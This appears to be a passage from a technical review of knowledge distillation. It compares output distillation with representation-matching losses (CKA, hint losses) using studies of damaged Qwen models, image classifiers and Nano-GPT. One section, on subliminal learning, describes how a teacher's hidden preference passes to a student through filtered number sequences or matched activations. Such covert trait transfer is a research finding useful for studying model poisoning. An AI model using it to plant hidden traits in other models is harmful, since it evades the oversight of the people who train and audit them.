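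Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, tried a general version of this with networks that classify handwritten digits. They changed the first layer's weights only along combinations of pixels that equaled zero in every training image. The networks' answers to those images stayed the same, and test error hardly changed. But with noise added to the pixels, the altered networks made more errors than the originals.

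A CKA score has the same limitation, because it measures how similar two networks are on only one set of inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) examines whether models that are similar on one dataset are also similar on another, and finds that this depends mainly on their training objective and less on their architecture or size.

### How free is the hidden layer?

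The examples so far show that representation and function can come apart, but not how much freedom a network has. Braun and colleagues worked this out exactly for a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

W₁ turns the input x into the hidden representation h = W₁x, and W₂ turns h into the output. The whole function is a single matrix, W₂W₁, so we can describe every pair of weight matrices that achieves the lowest training error.

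The hidden layer must carry the input directions that the task requires, but any invertible matrix may transform them, because W₂ can apply the inverse. It may also carry directions that vary in the training data without affecting the correct answer, provided that W₂ can cancel them. The weights for directions that never occur in training can take any value. The hidden representations can therefore have almost any geometry. For a toy task about items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues arranged them in the shape of an elephant, and the outputs remained correct.

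Two networks can also share W₁ but have different readouts, and so compute different functions from identical representations. This undermines both relational comparisons and linear prediction, the basis of the hint loss. When Braun and colleagues used one network's hidden layer to predict another's, success depended mainly on how much task-irrelevant information the first network carried, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function.

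The obvious next question is whether anything forces the representation to reflect the task. Good performance on new data does not, at least in these networks. Robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't either. With noise of variance σ², the expected extra error is

(σ²/2) · ‖W₂W₁‖²_F

Robustness to input noise depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the function the network computes. Two networks with the same function are therefore equally robust to input noise, even if their hidden layers differ.

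Noise in the weights is different because it affects each layer separately. Suppose a network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, and its two weights must multiply to 1. The weights could be balanced, as in 1 × 1, or unbalanced, as in 10 × 0.1. If each weight varies randomly with a small variance σ², the expected squared error for an input of 1 is about σ²(w₁² + w₂²), which is about 2σ² for the balanced network and 100σ² for the unbalanced one.

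If the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, the full network's error from weight noise grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X holds the training inputs as columns. The most robust network therefore keeps its hidden activations and readout weights small and doesn't encode irrelevant information. Braun and colleagues show that, for this network, the task completely determines the hidden layer's Gram matrix, although the activations can still rotate.

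According to the formulas for these robust networks, multiplying the hidden Gram matrix by itself gives the Gram matrix of the outputs. If teacher and student are both networks of this kind, a relational loss that makes the student match the teacher's hidden Gram matrix also makes it match the teacher's outputs on the training inputs, up to a rotation or reflection, such as the swap of "cat" and "dog" described earlier. Even in this favourable case, the student needs some information about the outputs to determine which class is which.

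The proofs cover only linear networks, but Braun and colleagues found a similar freedom in a nonlinear one with 1,024 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits. They changed its hidden activations for 1,024 training images to form a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. Ordinary training from small weights had instead produced a representation organised by digit, so trained networks may vary much less than this freedom allows.

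Matching outputs does not guarantee matching representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) reports image classifiers that perform similarly but have very dissimilar representations, in which some of the clusters had changed places.

### Restoring a damaged language model

Han tested the theory by resetting some or all of the layers in a copy of a language model to random weights, then trying to restore the copy from the original. The original, the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B, was the teacher, and the damaged copy was the student. The student kept the teacher's table of token vectors, which this model uses both to read tokens in and to score possible next tokens, so it started with the teacher's readout.

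One loss maximised CKA with the teacher at every layer, and the other was output distillation at temperature 1. Neither used labels. Han measured the student's agreement with the teacher on the next token, and how much higher the student's perplexity was than the teacher's. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability a model gives to the actual next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

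With all 24 layers reset, the results were:

| Training loss | CKA with teacher | Student's perplexity ÷ teacher's | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA only | 0.999 | about 3,000,000 | about 0 |
| Outputs only | 0.894 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.992 | 1.07 | 0.92 |

The student with the nearly perfect CKA predicted tokens much worse than uniform guessing would. Giving all 151,936 possible tokens equal probability would produce a perplexity of 151,936, about 6,600 times the teacher's perplexity of 22.9 in a related run. This student's perplexity was three million times the teacher's, which means it put high probability on wrong tokens. The student trained on outputs reproduced nearly all of the teacher's predictions, even though its internal geometry was visibly different.

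In a milder version, Han reset 40% of the middle layers. Training on CKA alone gave a CKA of 0.998 on new text from the training domain, but perplexity was 742 times the teacher's and agreement was 2%. On text from another domain, CKA was 0.53 in this run and averaged 0.61 over four runs. Perplexity there was 315 times the teacher's, which is closer than in the training domain even though the representations matched far less well. Adding text from the second domain to the training data raised CKA there from 0.53 to 0.996.

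A damaged copy is an unusual student, so Han also ran ordinary distillation from Qwen2.5-1.5B to an undamaged Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is narrower. This time the representation loss was a form of hint loss, with a learned linear projection at each matched layer. Han trained the student for 2,000 steps on Wikipedia text, with three random seeds for each loss.

| Training loss | Student's perplexity |
|---|---|
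| None | 21.15 |
| Hint loss only | above 1,000,000 in every run |
| Outputs only | 20.77 |
| Both | 20.94 |

Training with the hint loss alone ruined a working model. Adding the hint loss to output distillation raised perplexity for all three seeds, but only by 0.16 on average, which is less than 1%.

### Other explanations for the collapse

Han attributes the collapse to wrong coordinates. The results fit that explanation, but they don't single it out.

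One problem with the restoration experiments is that the CKA loss compared representations only at the last token of each passage, whereas the output loss compared predictions at every token. When Han matched outputs at the last token only, perplexity remained more than 700 times the teacher's. That is close to the 742 from the CKA loss under milder damage, although the two runs may have differed in other ways. Much of the apparent advantage of matching outputs could therefore come from supervising more tokens. A CKA loss over every token would have made the comparison fairer.

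The CKA scores are also hard to interpret. The damaged model already scored about 0.90 before any restoration, so the output-trained student's 0.894 isn't evidence that it resembled its teacher internally. Width alone can also produce such scores. On 100 inputs, two random layers with 896 units each, as in this model, would have a CKA of about 0.90.

The collapse could also be due to the student missing small directions of the teacher's representation, which can happen even at a CKA of 0.999. Han rejects this explanation because another loss, the squared difference between normalised Gram matrices, also cannot detect rotation. But that loss is exactly 2(1 − CKA), so it is just as insensitive to small directions and isn't an independent check. And CKA's inability to detect a rotation doesn't show that a rotation caused the collapse.

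Two tests could distinguish between the explanations. The first is to freeze the CKA-trained student and fit a new readout. If agreement returned, the student's coordinates had not matched those the old readout expected. If it didn't, the student had lost information or encoded it in a form the new readout couldn't use. Han does not report this test. The second is to train with plain squared error, which penalizes a student whose representation is a rotated copy of the teacher's. A student that matched the teacher's last layer under this loss should work with the teacher's readout. Han trained students with squared error and reports a CKA of 0.967 after the heaviest damage, but does not report their perplexity or agreement.

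A check on a very small network is not much more informative, because the student didn't match its teacher's representation closely (CKA reached only 0.79). This network had no normalisation, so the next layer could undo any rotation exactly. On a two-class problem, training on representations gave 50% agreement with the teacher, which is no better than chance, while training on outputs gave nearly 100%.

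In the experiment with two model sizes, the readout received no gradient from the hint loss, so nothing kept it compatible with the layers below it as training changed them. The learned projection couldn't help, because it is used only to compute the loss and isn't part of the student itself. Han repeated the experiment with tiny transformers and recomputed the best linear projection at every step, to rule out a badly trained one. Agreement was 3% with the hint loss alone, 21% with outputs alone and 23% with both. A poor projection is therefore an unlikely cause of the 3% result, but with the hint loss alone the student's own readout still never learned to use the new representation.

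The evidence is also narrow. It comes mostly from one family of language models, and the experiment on different widths used one pair of models and three seeds. The undamaged student in that experiment had little room to improve, since even output distillation lowered its perplexity by only 0.38.

Most importantly, no student was trained with a task loss, whereas the methods in the previous section also train the student on labels, the teacher's outputs or both. Han's results are good evidence that a representation loss alone can't be relied on to produce a working network. They are much weaker evidence of what it contributes when another loss already trains the student to give correct answers.

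### When a task loss trains the readout

A task loss largely solves the problem of wrong coordinates, because the readout can learn from examples to undo the rotation. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give a general reason to expect this. They prove that if two representations can each be perfectly reconstructed from the other using a permitted family of maps, and the readouts can include those maps, then the two are equally useful for any task that depends only on the input.

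They tested the idea on 58 image classifiers, comparing 12,459 pairs of layers. For each pair, they joined the early layers of one network to the readout of the other through a small trained layer, a procedure called stitching. They did this in both directions and compared the combined network's accuracy with that of the network that supplied the readout. The probability that stitching preserved more than 95% of the accuracy approached 1 as the share of variance that each representation could explain in the other approached 1. Many pairs with low similarity also stitched well, so similarity was sufficient but not necessary for two representations to be similarly useful.

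This is the best evidence here in favour of representation matching, and it doesn't contradict the example with the missing feature. The proof requires perfect reconstruction, while the student in that example explains 99% of the teacher's variance and still can't do the task. The experiment also used only classifiers trained on labels, and compared only networks trained on the same dataset. Class information probably accounted for a good deal of the variance in their representations, and training a student only to match representations doesn't particularly encourage that.

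Two networks can also give different answers even when their representations are equally useful for a task. In the example with the four points of the square, if the correct label for input 4 is A but the teacher answers D, a student with a perfectly matched representation and a readout trained on labels can learn to answer A. It then becomes more accurate than its teacher but agrees with it less. A readout trained on the teacher's outputs would learn D.

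If the layers below the readout stay frozen after matching, no readout can restore a small direction that the student has lost. If the task loss trains the whole student, it can restore that direction with little effect on the CKA loss. But training on labels only preserves directions that help predict them. Suppose the teacher uses a small direction to register that one particular cat looks rather like a fox. Predicting the label "cat" doesn't require that direction, and losing it barely changes the CKA loss, so the student may lose it without any effect on accuracy. Output distillation encourages the student to keep it, as long as it changes the teacher's probabilities.

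Training on labels or teacher outputs does not determine how a student behaves on inputs outside the training set. Han repeated the restoration with Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model whose readout has its own weights. He trained the readout along with the damaged layers, using both the output loss and CKA. On text from the training domain, perplexity was 1.2 times the teacher's and agreement was 94%, but on text from the other domain, perplexity was 211 times the teacher's and agreement was 7%. Adding text from that other domain to the training data changed its figures to 1.4 times and 82%.

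A language model's own writing can also give it inputs unlike the text it learned from, because each word it chooses becomes part of its next input. In another run, Han restored a damaged Qwen2.5-0.5B using only the outputs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the two models agreed on about 98% of next tokens in existing text. When the student wrote freely, its text was fluent at first, but it drifted from what the teacher would have written, invented details and tended to get stuck repeating itself.

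## How closely do distilled students reproduce their teachers' predictions?

Output distillation trains the student on the same probabilities used to measure agreement, so it is the obvious baseline for judging any loss on hidden layers. It reproduces the teacher less closely than one might expect. Stanton and colleagues distilled image classifiers into students with the same design as their teachers, so the students could in principle have copied them perfectly. On one common set of photographs, the student's answers still differed from the teacher's on more than a fifth of new images.

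### Students with room for a perfect copy

Stanton and colleagues wanted the closest copy they could get, so their main experiments used only the teacher's probabilities and no labels. For an easy task, they trained a small digit classifier on 200 images, to about 85% accuracy, and distilled it into a network with the same architecture using 60,000 images of digits and up to 700,000 more of handwritten characters. The student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images, so it had copied nearly all the teacher's mistakes too.

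Matching the teacher was much harder on CIFAR-100. A 56-layer student agreed with its 56-layer teacher on less than 80% of test images, even after Stanton and colleagues added tens of thousands of artificial images to the training set. With few artificial images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, but it lost this advantage as its predictions moved closer to the teacher's.

Students agreed more often with ensembles, which average the probabilities of several networks, than with single teachers. Agreement with a five-network ensemble was 84.5% with ordinary training images and 86% with the best of many methods of altering them. On ImageNet, agreement was 85.5% with a single teacher and 88.4% with an ensemble of five. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, agreement rose from 86.5% with a single teacher to 90.8% with five.

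In Stanton and colleagues' teacher-swap control, students of a different teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as closely as its own students did, so much of the agreement between a student and its teacher does not come from copying that teacher.

### Why the copy fails

Limited capacity can't explain why students fail to match their teachers' predictions, since a student with the same architecture as its teacher can represent it exactly. Making the student twice as deep as the networks in the ensemble raised agreement by only two or three points.

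Perhaps the students saw too few images, or the wrong ones. A teacher is unusually confident about images it trained on, so its probabilities there may reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained teachers on half of CIFAR-100 and distilled students on the same half, the other half, or both. Students that learned from the unseen half agreed with the teacher more, but the best agreement was still only about 85%. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, went much further and gave students up to 20 times as many images as the teacher had seen. Agreement on training and test images converged, but to a value below 100%. (They had not tuned the training settings for this experiment, so better settings might raise that value.)

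The remaining possible explanation for the mismatch is the training process. With 50,000 artificial images, the CIFAR-100 student matched its teacher on only 95% of its training images. When Stanton and colleagues also rotated, flipped and recoloured the training images, agreement fell to 60%. Longer training helped a little, raising a smaller, 20-layer student's agreement with its teacher on training images from 79% after 300 passes through the data to 83% after 5,000.

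A solution certainly existed, because the teacher's own weights would have given perfect agreement. Stanton and colleagues tested whether training could find it from nearby. They started the 20-layer student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights θ_T and random weights θ_R:

θ_S = λθ_T + (1 − λ)θ_R

With λ at 0.25 or below, the student converged to a poor solution and often disagreed with the teacher. At 0.375, their agreement was nearly 100%. The loss apparently has many local minima, and a student that starts too far from the teacher converges to the wrong one.

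Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights made almost no difference to their agreement on test images, which was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from a different random start. CKA between student and teacher rose slightly at all three layers measured, for example from 0.925 to 0.937 at the middle one. So two networks can have a CKA above 0.9 in their middle layers and still give different answers to about 23% of images, even when one learned from the other's outputs.

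If students fail to match their teachers because training ends in the wrong basin of the loss landscape, a representation loss could in principle help by guiding the early layers. Romero and colleagues introduced hints for much the same reason, but they measured accuracy, which doesn't show whether a student has reached its teacher's solution or a different good one.

### How much agreement comes from the teacher?

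Mason-Williams and colleagues trained more than 4,000 networks on images, sounds and text to separate copying from ordinary agreement. They compared each student with its teacher in four ways:

- Prediction disagreement is 100% minus agreement.
- Rank disagreement is the share of places that differ when each network lists all the possible answers from most to least likely.
- Activation distance is, despite its name, the straight-line distance between the two networks' output probabilities.
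- Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of two KL divergences, from each network's probabilities to the midpoint between them.

They used two controls. The first was an independent student that saw the training data in a different order from the teacher. When student and teacher had the same design, it also had the teacher's starting weights. The second was the student from the opening section whose "teacher" gives every class the same probability. They counted knowledge as transferred only if most of the four measures improved significantly over both controls.

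The table gives agreement with one teacher per task at T = 1. 90% of the loss came from the teacher and 10% from the labels.

| Task | Teacher and student | Independent student | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Same design | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | Same design | 84.7% | 84.9% |
| TinyImageNet, teacher trained on altered photographs | Same design | 80.4% | 86.4% |
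| TinyImageNet photographs | Smaller student | 50.2% | 50.3% |
| ImageNet photographs | Smaller student | 73.6% | 76.5% |
| Spoken commands | Same design | 85.6% | 88.6% |
| City sounds | Same design | 80.8% | 82.0% |
| Shakespeare, next character | Same design | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| Shakespeare, next character | Smaller student | 74.8% | 78.6% |

The teacher's contribution ranges from almost nothing to about six points. The gradient of the loss explains a good deal of this variation. At T = 1, with α as the teacher's weight, the gradient for the student's score for class k is

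∂L/∂z_k = p_k^S − [(1 − α) · y_k + α · p_k^T]

where p^S and p^T are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Training pulls the student towards the mixture in brackets. If the teacher is certain of the correct label on every training image, p^T equals y and the mixture is just the label, so the teacher adds nothing. The first TinyImageNet teacher was close to this, with 99.98% of its training images right. The teacher that trained on altered photographs got only 84% right, and its students gained six points of agreement instead of 0.2.

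### Copied mistakes

Mason-Williams and colleagues also measured agreement separately on the inputs that the teacher got right and wrong. In the Shakespeare experiment with identical networks, distillation raised agreement over the better control by about 10 points where the teacher was wrong but only about 2 points where it was right. With the second TinyImageNet teacher, the gain on its mistakes was about 12 points. As the student's width grew from 10% to 100% of the teacher's, the gain in agreement rose about 2.4 times on the teacher's correct answers and more than 5 times on its mistakes.

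They conclude that distillation favours the teacher's errors and warn about the implications for safety. The numbers support a less alarming reading, because two accurate networks already agree on most of what the teacher gets right, which leaves little room for improvement there. Suppose the Shakespeare control agreed with the teacher on 90% of the teacher's correct answers. It would then have to agree on roughly 57% of the teacher's errors to reach its overall agreement of about 76%. That would leave gaps of 10 and 43 points, and distillation's gains of 2 and 10 points would close between a fifth and a quarter of each. Under that assumption, the student copies right and wrong answers about equally well.

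Inherited errors are still a practical concern for anyone who adopts a distilled model. Where the teacher is right, the student could usually have learned the answer from the labels, so the teacher's influence consists mainly of errors that an independent student would not have made.

### Agreement when the student matches a hidden layer

Mason-Williams and colleagues repeated the Shakespeare experiment with a loss on hidden activations in place of the loss on the teacher's outputs. Teacher and student were both Nano-GPT, a small language model with six blocks of layers, and the new loss was the squared error between their activations after one block.

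| What the student matched | Agreement with teacher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (independent student) | 75.4% | 57.4% |
| Activations after block 4 | 75.9% | 57.0% |
| Activations after block 5 | 79.6% | 57.6% |
| Output probabilities | 81.8% | 58.1% |

Matching block 5 gave about two-thirds of the gain from matching outputs, while matching block 4 gave almost none. (Mason-Williams and colleagues print a less favourable control beside the block results, with 74.8% agreement. All six of its figures are identical to those of the smaller student in another experiment, so the table uses the Nano-GPT control instead.)

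Matching the later block probably works better because less of the network lies between it and the output. The comparison covers only one teacher. Also, a 90% weight on squared error isn't equivalent to a 90% weight on KL divergence, so tuning the weights could change the size of the gap.

Matching block 5 beat output distillation on one measure, rank disagreement, with 0.874 compared with 0.891. The independent student's figure was 0.910. At T = 1, the output loss depends mostly on the few characters to which the teacher assigns high probability, and it hardly constrains the order of the rest. Activations late in the network help determine the scores of all 65 characters. Output distillation at a higher temperature, which gives unlikely characters more weight, also reduced the smaller student's rank disagreement, from 0.911 at T = 1 to 0.876 at T = 4, but the student's top answers agreed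 with the teacher's less often.

These figures are far better than Han's for a hidden-layer loss alone, where agreement was close to zero. The Shakespeare students also learned from labels, which trained their readouts, and they started from the teacher's initial weights. This shared start may have kept their coordinates close enough to the teacher's for plain squared error to be a reasonable target.

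### Do students that match outputs develop the same features?

Lanzillotta and colleagues compared the last hidden layer of teachers and students unit by unit. Their score is the inner product of the two networks' activations, averaged over test images and scaled so that identical networks score 1. For an 18-layer network, distilled students scored between 0.40 and 0.49, while students trained on labels scored just over 0.5. For a small convolutional network, distilled students scored about 0.79 and students trained on labels about 0.84. Scores were low even when student and teacher started from the same weights.

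By this measure, distillation did not bring the student's features closer to the teacher's. But the score drops if the student has the same features in a different order. Even unrelated networks also get a positive score, because these layers never output negative numbers.

CKA, which ignores the order of units, gave a different result. On images, distilled students had a higher CKA with the teacher than label-trained students did, especially when training data was scarce. Students of the same teacher also resembled one another more than any other pair of networks did. On language, distilled students often had a lower CKA with the teacher than label-trained students did.

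The rise on images is surprising, because the loss compares only outputs. If W is the readout's weights and h(x) is the hidden representation of input x, written as a row, then matching the logits requires

h_S(x) W_S W_Sᵀ h_S(x′)ᵀ = h_T(x) W_T W_Tᵀ h_T(x′)ᵀ

for every pair of training inputs x and x′. The hidden Gram matrices would match too if WWᵀ were a multiple of the identity in both networks. With 160 hidden units and ten classes, it can't be, because its rank is at most ten. Lanzillotta and colleagues suggest that a known tendency of trained classifiers may fill the gap, in which each class's representations cluster around one point and line up with the readout's weights.

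They also found that students with larger gains in agreement had larger gains in accuracy. With about a tenth of CIFAR-100's training images, students trained on labels were 35% accurate and distilled students were 61% accurate. With all the images, distillation added only two percentage points. Stanton and colleagues had found no such consistent link with full datasets, where an independent student is already nearly as good as its teacher, so copying the teacher can improve it less.

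### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's preferences from unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A language model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and the researchers filter out any reference to the trait and train a second copy of the same model on what remains. That copy then tends to name the owl as its favourite animal. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues got the effect reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also with the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B.

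In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), Li, Ying and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with a preference for cats. After training on the teacher's numbers, the student answered "cat" in 91.1% of 2,000 answers, compared with 2.9% for a control student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

Cloud and colleagues found little transfer between different base models and explained this with a theorem about gradient steps. A simple version needs only a few lines. Let θ₀ be the starting weights of both networks and δ the small change that training made to the teacher's. Let J hold the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, for whatever inputs the student will train on. The teacher's outputs on those inputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. One gradient step on half the squared error, with learning rate η, changes the student's weights by

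Δ = η · JᵀJδ

so that

δ · Δ = η · ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The student's step never points away from the teacher, whatever the inputs. If δ was a gradient step that lowered some loss, such as one that trains a love of owls, the student's step also lowers that loss unless Jδ is zero. The argument fails if the student and teacher start from different weights, because their outputs then differ for reasons unrelated to δ.

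Li and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer. Besides its ten class scores, the network had extra outputs that played no part in the teacher's training. The student learned to match only these extra outputs, on images of pure noise. It still classified 75.2% of real digits correctly when it started from the teacher's initial weights, compared with 9.5% when it started from different weights. When they froze the hidden layer, accuracy stayed at chance.

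The extra outputs are a fixed linear function of the hidden layer, so this experiment is a form of representation matching. The student's class readout worked without training because the teacher's hidden layer had developed alongside a readout with the same starting weights.

### Which shared starting point matters?

In Stanton and colleagues' experiment, sharing initial weights made no difference to agreement, but their student had the teacher's class probabilities for relevant images, so it didn't depend on a hidden signal. The theorem also applies only when the teacher is still close to its starting point, and their teacher had trained from random weights to a finished classifier. In the number experiments, teacher and student start from the same finished language model, and the teacher moves only slightly. This resembles the run in which Stanton and colleagues started the student more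 than a third of the way to the teacher's final weights, where it reached nearly perfect agreement.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated the two kinds of shared start in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* by using versions of Pythia, a small language model, that differed in their initial random weights, the order of their training data, or both. They repeated the number experiment with many training settings and counted the runs in which the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

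| Teacher's and student's base models | Runs above every control | Median rise in probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same finished model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer was statistically significant in every row, so it doesn't require a shared start. But most of the effect disappeared when the finished models differed, even if they had begun from identical random weights. In a second model family, OLMo, the median rise was 9.6 points when the finished models were the same and between 2.1 and 3.4 points when they differed.

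Some of the signal is simply how often the teacher uses particular numbers. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies as the first numbers in its answers. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and OLMo students 5% to 36%. Numbers that a biased teacher uses unusually often could also influence a model that shares no weights with it.

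The preference transferred in all four conditions when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of the numbers it generated. Sharing a finished model with the teacher gave students no consistent advantage. The full probabilities include those for animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced transfer. Some transfer remained between copies of the same model, but almost none remained from one Pythia model to a larger one.

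Blank and colleagues attribute the dependence on a shared model to how models represent concepts. They found that the teacher's instruction acts much like adding one fixed vector to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Removing this vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers almost eliminated the effect. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, so a vector that means "cat" in one may not mean that in another. Similarly, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that students imitate their teachers at the level of individual activations. Blank and colleagues also concluded that the effect requires an adaptive optimiser and low-rank training, which learns only a small correction to the weights, but Tang and colleagues produced the effect without either.

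Li and colleagues passed on the cat preference by matching activations directly. The student and teacher came from the same Qwen model, and the student was trained to match the teacher's hidden state on a random selection of its 3,584 dimensions. With 500 dimensions, the student chose "cat" about 88% of the time, close to the teacher's 90%. With two to five dimensions it did so 50% to 63% of the time, and with one, only about 6%. A hidden-layer loss can therefore pass on a behaviour through a small fraction of the dimensions when student and teacher already share coordinates and a readout. Most distillation for compression starts without that advantage, because a student with narrower layers than its teacher can't copy the teacher's weights.

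## Which of the teacher's habits does the student pick up?

A student can give the same answers as its teacher while looking at different parts of an image or ignoring different changes to it. Ojha and colleagues compared how well three losses transfer these habits: output distillation at T = 4, a hint loss at a middle layer, and contrastive distillation at the penultimate layer. Every student also learned from labels, and most results are averages of two runs.

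Distillation hardly changed accuracy on ImageNet. ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, classified 70.0% of photographs correctly when trained alone and between 70.6% and 71.0% when trained with a 50-layer teacher from the same family. Its habits often changed more than its accuracy did. All the networks in this table are convolutional.

| Habit | Independent student | Output loss | Hint loss | Contrastive loss |
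|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled by images made to fool the teacher (ResNet-50 to ResNet-18) | 44.2% | 52.0% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
| The same (VGG-19 to VGG-11) | 62.3% | 69.7% | 79.8% | 70.5% |
| Gives a photograph and its recoloured copy the same class | 71.3% | 82.1% | 72.2% | 79.4% |
| Gives two random crops of a photograph the same class | 50.3% | 56.3% | 50.2% | 55.1% |
| Classifies by shape instead of texture | 21% | 50% | 24% | 25% |
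| Agrees with the teacher on sketches | 33.6% | 37.6% | 37.2% | 40.5% |
| Recognises coloured digits after training on grey ones | 72.9% | 91.8% | 97.1% | 84.0% |

### Where the student looks and what fools it

Ojha and colleagues compared networks using Grad-CAM maps, which estimate how much each region of an image contributes to a class's score. For 5,000 photographs, they checked whether the distilled student's map or the independent student's was closer to the teacher's. If distillation had no effect, each would be closer about half the time. The distilled student's map was closer well over half the time with output and contrastive distillation, and over half the time by a smaller margin with the hint loss.

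They also tested adversarial images, which are photographs altered very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. They made these by repeating one step five times:

x ← clip(x + a · sign(∇ₓJ))

J is the teacher's classification loss on image x, so its gradient ∇ₓJ shows how to change each pixel to make the teacher more wrong. The step size is a, and clip keeps every pixel close to its original value. The calculation uses the teacher's weights, which the student never has access to.

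About 85% of the adversarial images fooled the ResNet-50 teacher. Of those, 44.2% also fooled the independent student, compared with 48% to 52% for the distilled students. This effect didn't depend on better accuracy, since it also appeared in settings where the distilled students were no more accurate than the independent one.

To test whether distillation makes a student easier to fool in general, Ojha and colleagues attacked the students of a VGG-19 teacher, an older convolutional design, with images made to fool an unrelated ResNet-18. These images fooled the independent student 69.0% of the time and the distilled students 70.5% to 70.7%. With images made to fool the teacher itself, the gap was 7 to 17 percentage points, so most of the added vulnerability was specific to the teacher.

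### Colour, shape and unfamiliar kinds of image

The colour experiment is the strongest evidence of inheritance because it also swapped the teacher. The opening section gave the result for output distillation, and this section gives the results for all three losses. The independent student scored 71.3%.

| Loss | Student of colour-trained teacher | Student of ordinary teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 82.1% | 74.0% |
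| Contrastive | 79.4% | 71.3% |
| Hint, middle layer | 72.2% | 72.4% |

The choice of teacher changed the student's score by about eight points with output or contrastive distillation, but made no difference with the hint loss. Output distillation raised the score by nearly three points even with the ordinary teacher, so about a quarter of its total gain had nothing to do with colour training. Soft labels alone don't explain the rest, because the student's colour invariance barely rose when Ojha and colleagues replaced the teacher's probabilities with randomly softened labels.

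Students trained with output or contrastive distillation also became less sensitive to how a photograph was cropped or shifted, but those trained with the hint loss again did not. Those experiments compared distilled students only with independent ones.

Shape bias was harder to pass on. The test uses images that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and shape bias is the share of correct answers that match the shape. The teacher, which was trained on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, had a shape bias of 81%. With a small weight on the teacher's outputs, the student's shape bias rose from 21% to 26%, and with a large weight it rose to 50%. But the large weight also passed on the teacher's main weakness, low accuracy on ordinary photographs. The student's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 61.5%, close to the teacher's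 60.2%.

Increasing the hint loss's weight 500-fold raised shape bias only from 22% to 24%, so a low weight doesn't explain its poor result. The contrastive loss's weight was increased only by half, which is a less thorough test.

Students also agreed more with their teachers on kinds of image that they had not trained on. With a VGG-19 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, contrastive distillation raised agreement by about 7 points on sketches and 9 on stylised photographs, compared with less than 3 on ordinary photographs. The largest rise, from 13% to 38%, was on a set of simplified images, although the hint loss lowered agreement on that set to 10%. The study's table labels this set silhouettes, while its text describes a similar rise for edge drawings. Contrastive distillation did best on all five unfamiliar sets for this pair, but output distillation did best on all five when teacher and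 student were both Swin transformers, so neither loss is generally better.

### The depth of the matched layer

The hint loss transferred colour invariance poorly mainly because of where Ojha and colleagues applied it. When they tried it at seven points in the network, from an early layer to the logits, the student's colour invariance increased the deeper they applied the loss.

A representation-matching loss can pass on only what the teacher has computed by the matched layer. Suppose the teacher's middle layer still encodes colour and its later layers discard it. A student that matches the middle layer perfectly also encodes colour there, but the loss doesn't train the student's later layers to discard it. Contrastive distillation also matches a representation, but it does so immediately before the readout, where less of the teacher's computation remains.

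Matching a middle layer is sometimes enough to pass on the teacher's weaknesses. For the VGG pair, the hint loss made the student most vulnerable to the teacher's adversarial images. For one pair on CIFAR-100, it raised the share of these images that fooled the student from 31% to 63%, while the other two losses raised it to about 49%. The altered pixels may affect features that the teacher has already computed by the middle layer, although nobody tested this.

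The digit experiment also favoured the hint loss. The teacher learned from grey digits, digits on coloured backgrounds and digits pasted onto patches of photographs, while the students learned only from the grey ones. Ojha and colleagues compared decision boundaries, where a network's answer changes, by choosing three images at a time and having the teacher and student classify points on the plane through them. They then measured how much the two networks' regions for each class overlapped, with 1 meaning complete overlap.

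| Digits | Independent | Output loss | Hint loss | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.911 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.906 |
| Coloured | 0.416 | 0.671 | 0.798 | 0.473 |
| On photograph patches | 0.469 | 0.587 | 0.654 | 0.486 |

The student trained with the hint loss had the boundary closest to the teacher's on both unfamiliar kinds of digit. The matched layer was the second of two convolutional layers, and only two fully connected layers followed it. The teacher and student also had the same architecture.

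Closer boundaries didn't always mean better accuracy. On photograph patches, the output-distilled student got 67.9% of digits right and the student with the hint loss got 64.1%. Output distillation also did best in a similar test with photographs of objects, where the teacher had trained on four sources and the students on three. Accuracy on the fourth source was 72% with output distillation, 68% with hints, 62% with contrastive distillation and 54% for the independent student.

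These gains are large, but neither experiment tried a different teacher. A comparison with a teacher trained only on the kinds of images the student was trained on would have shown how much of the gain came from the original teacher's knowledge of other kinds.

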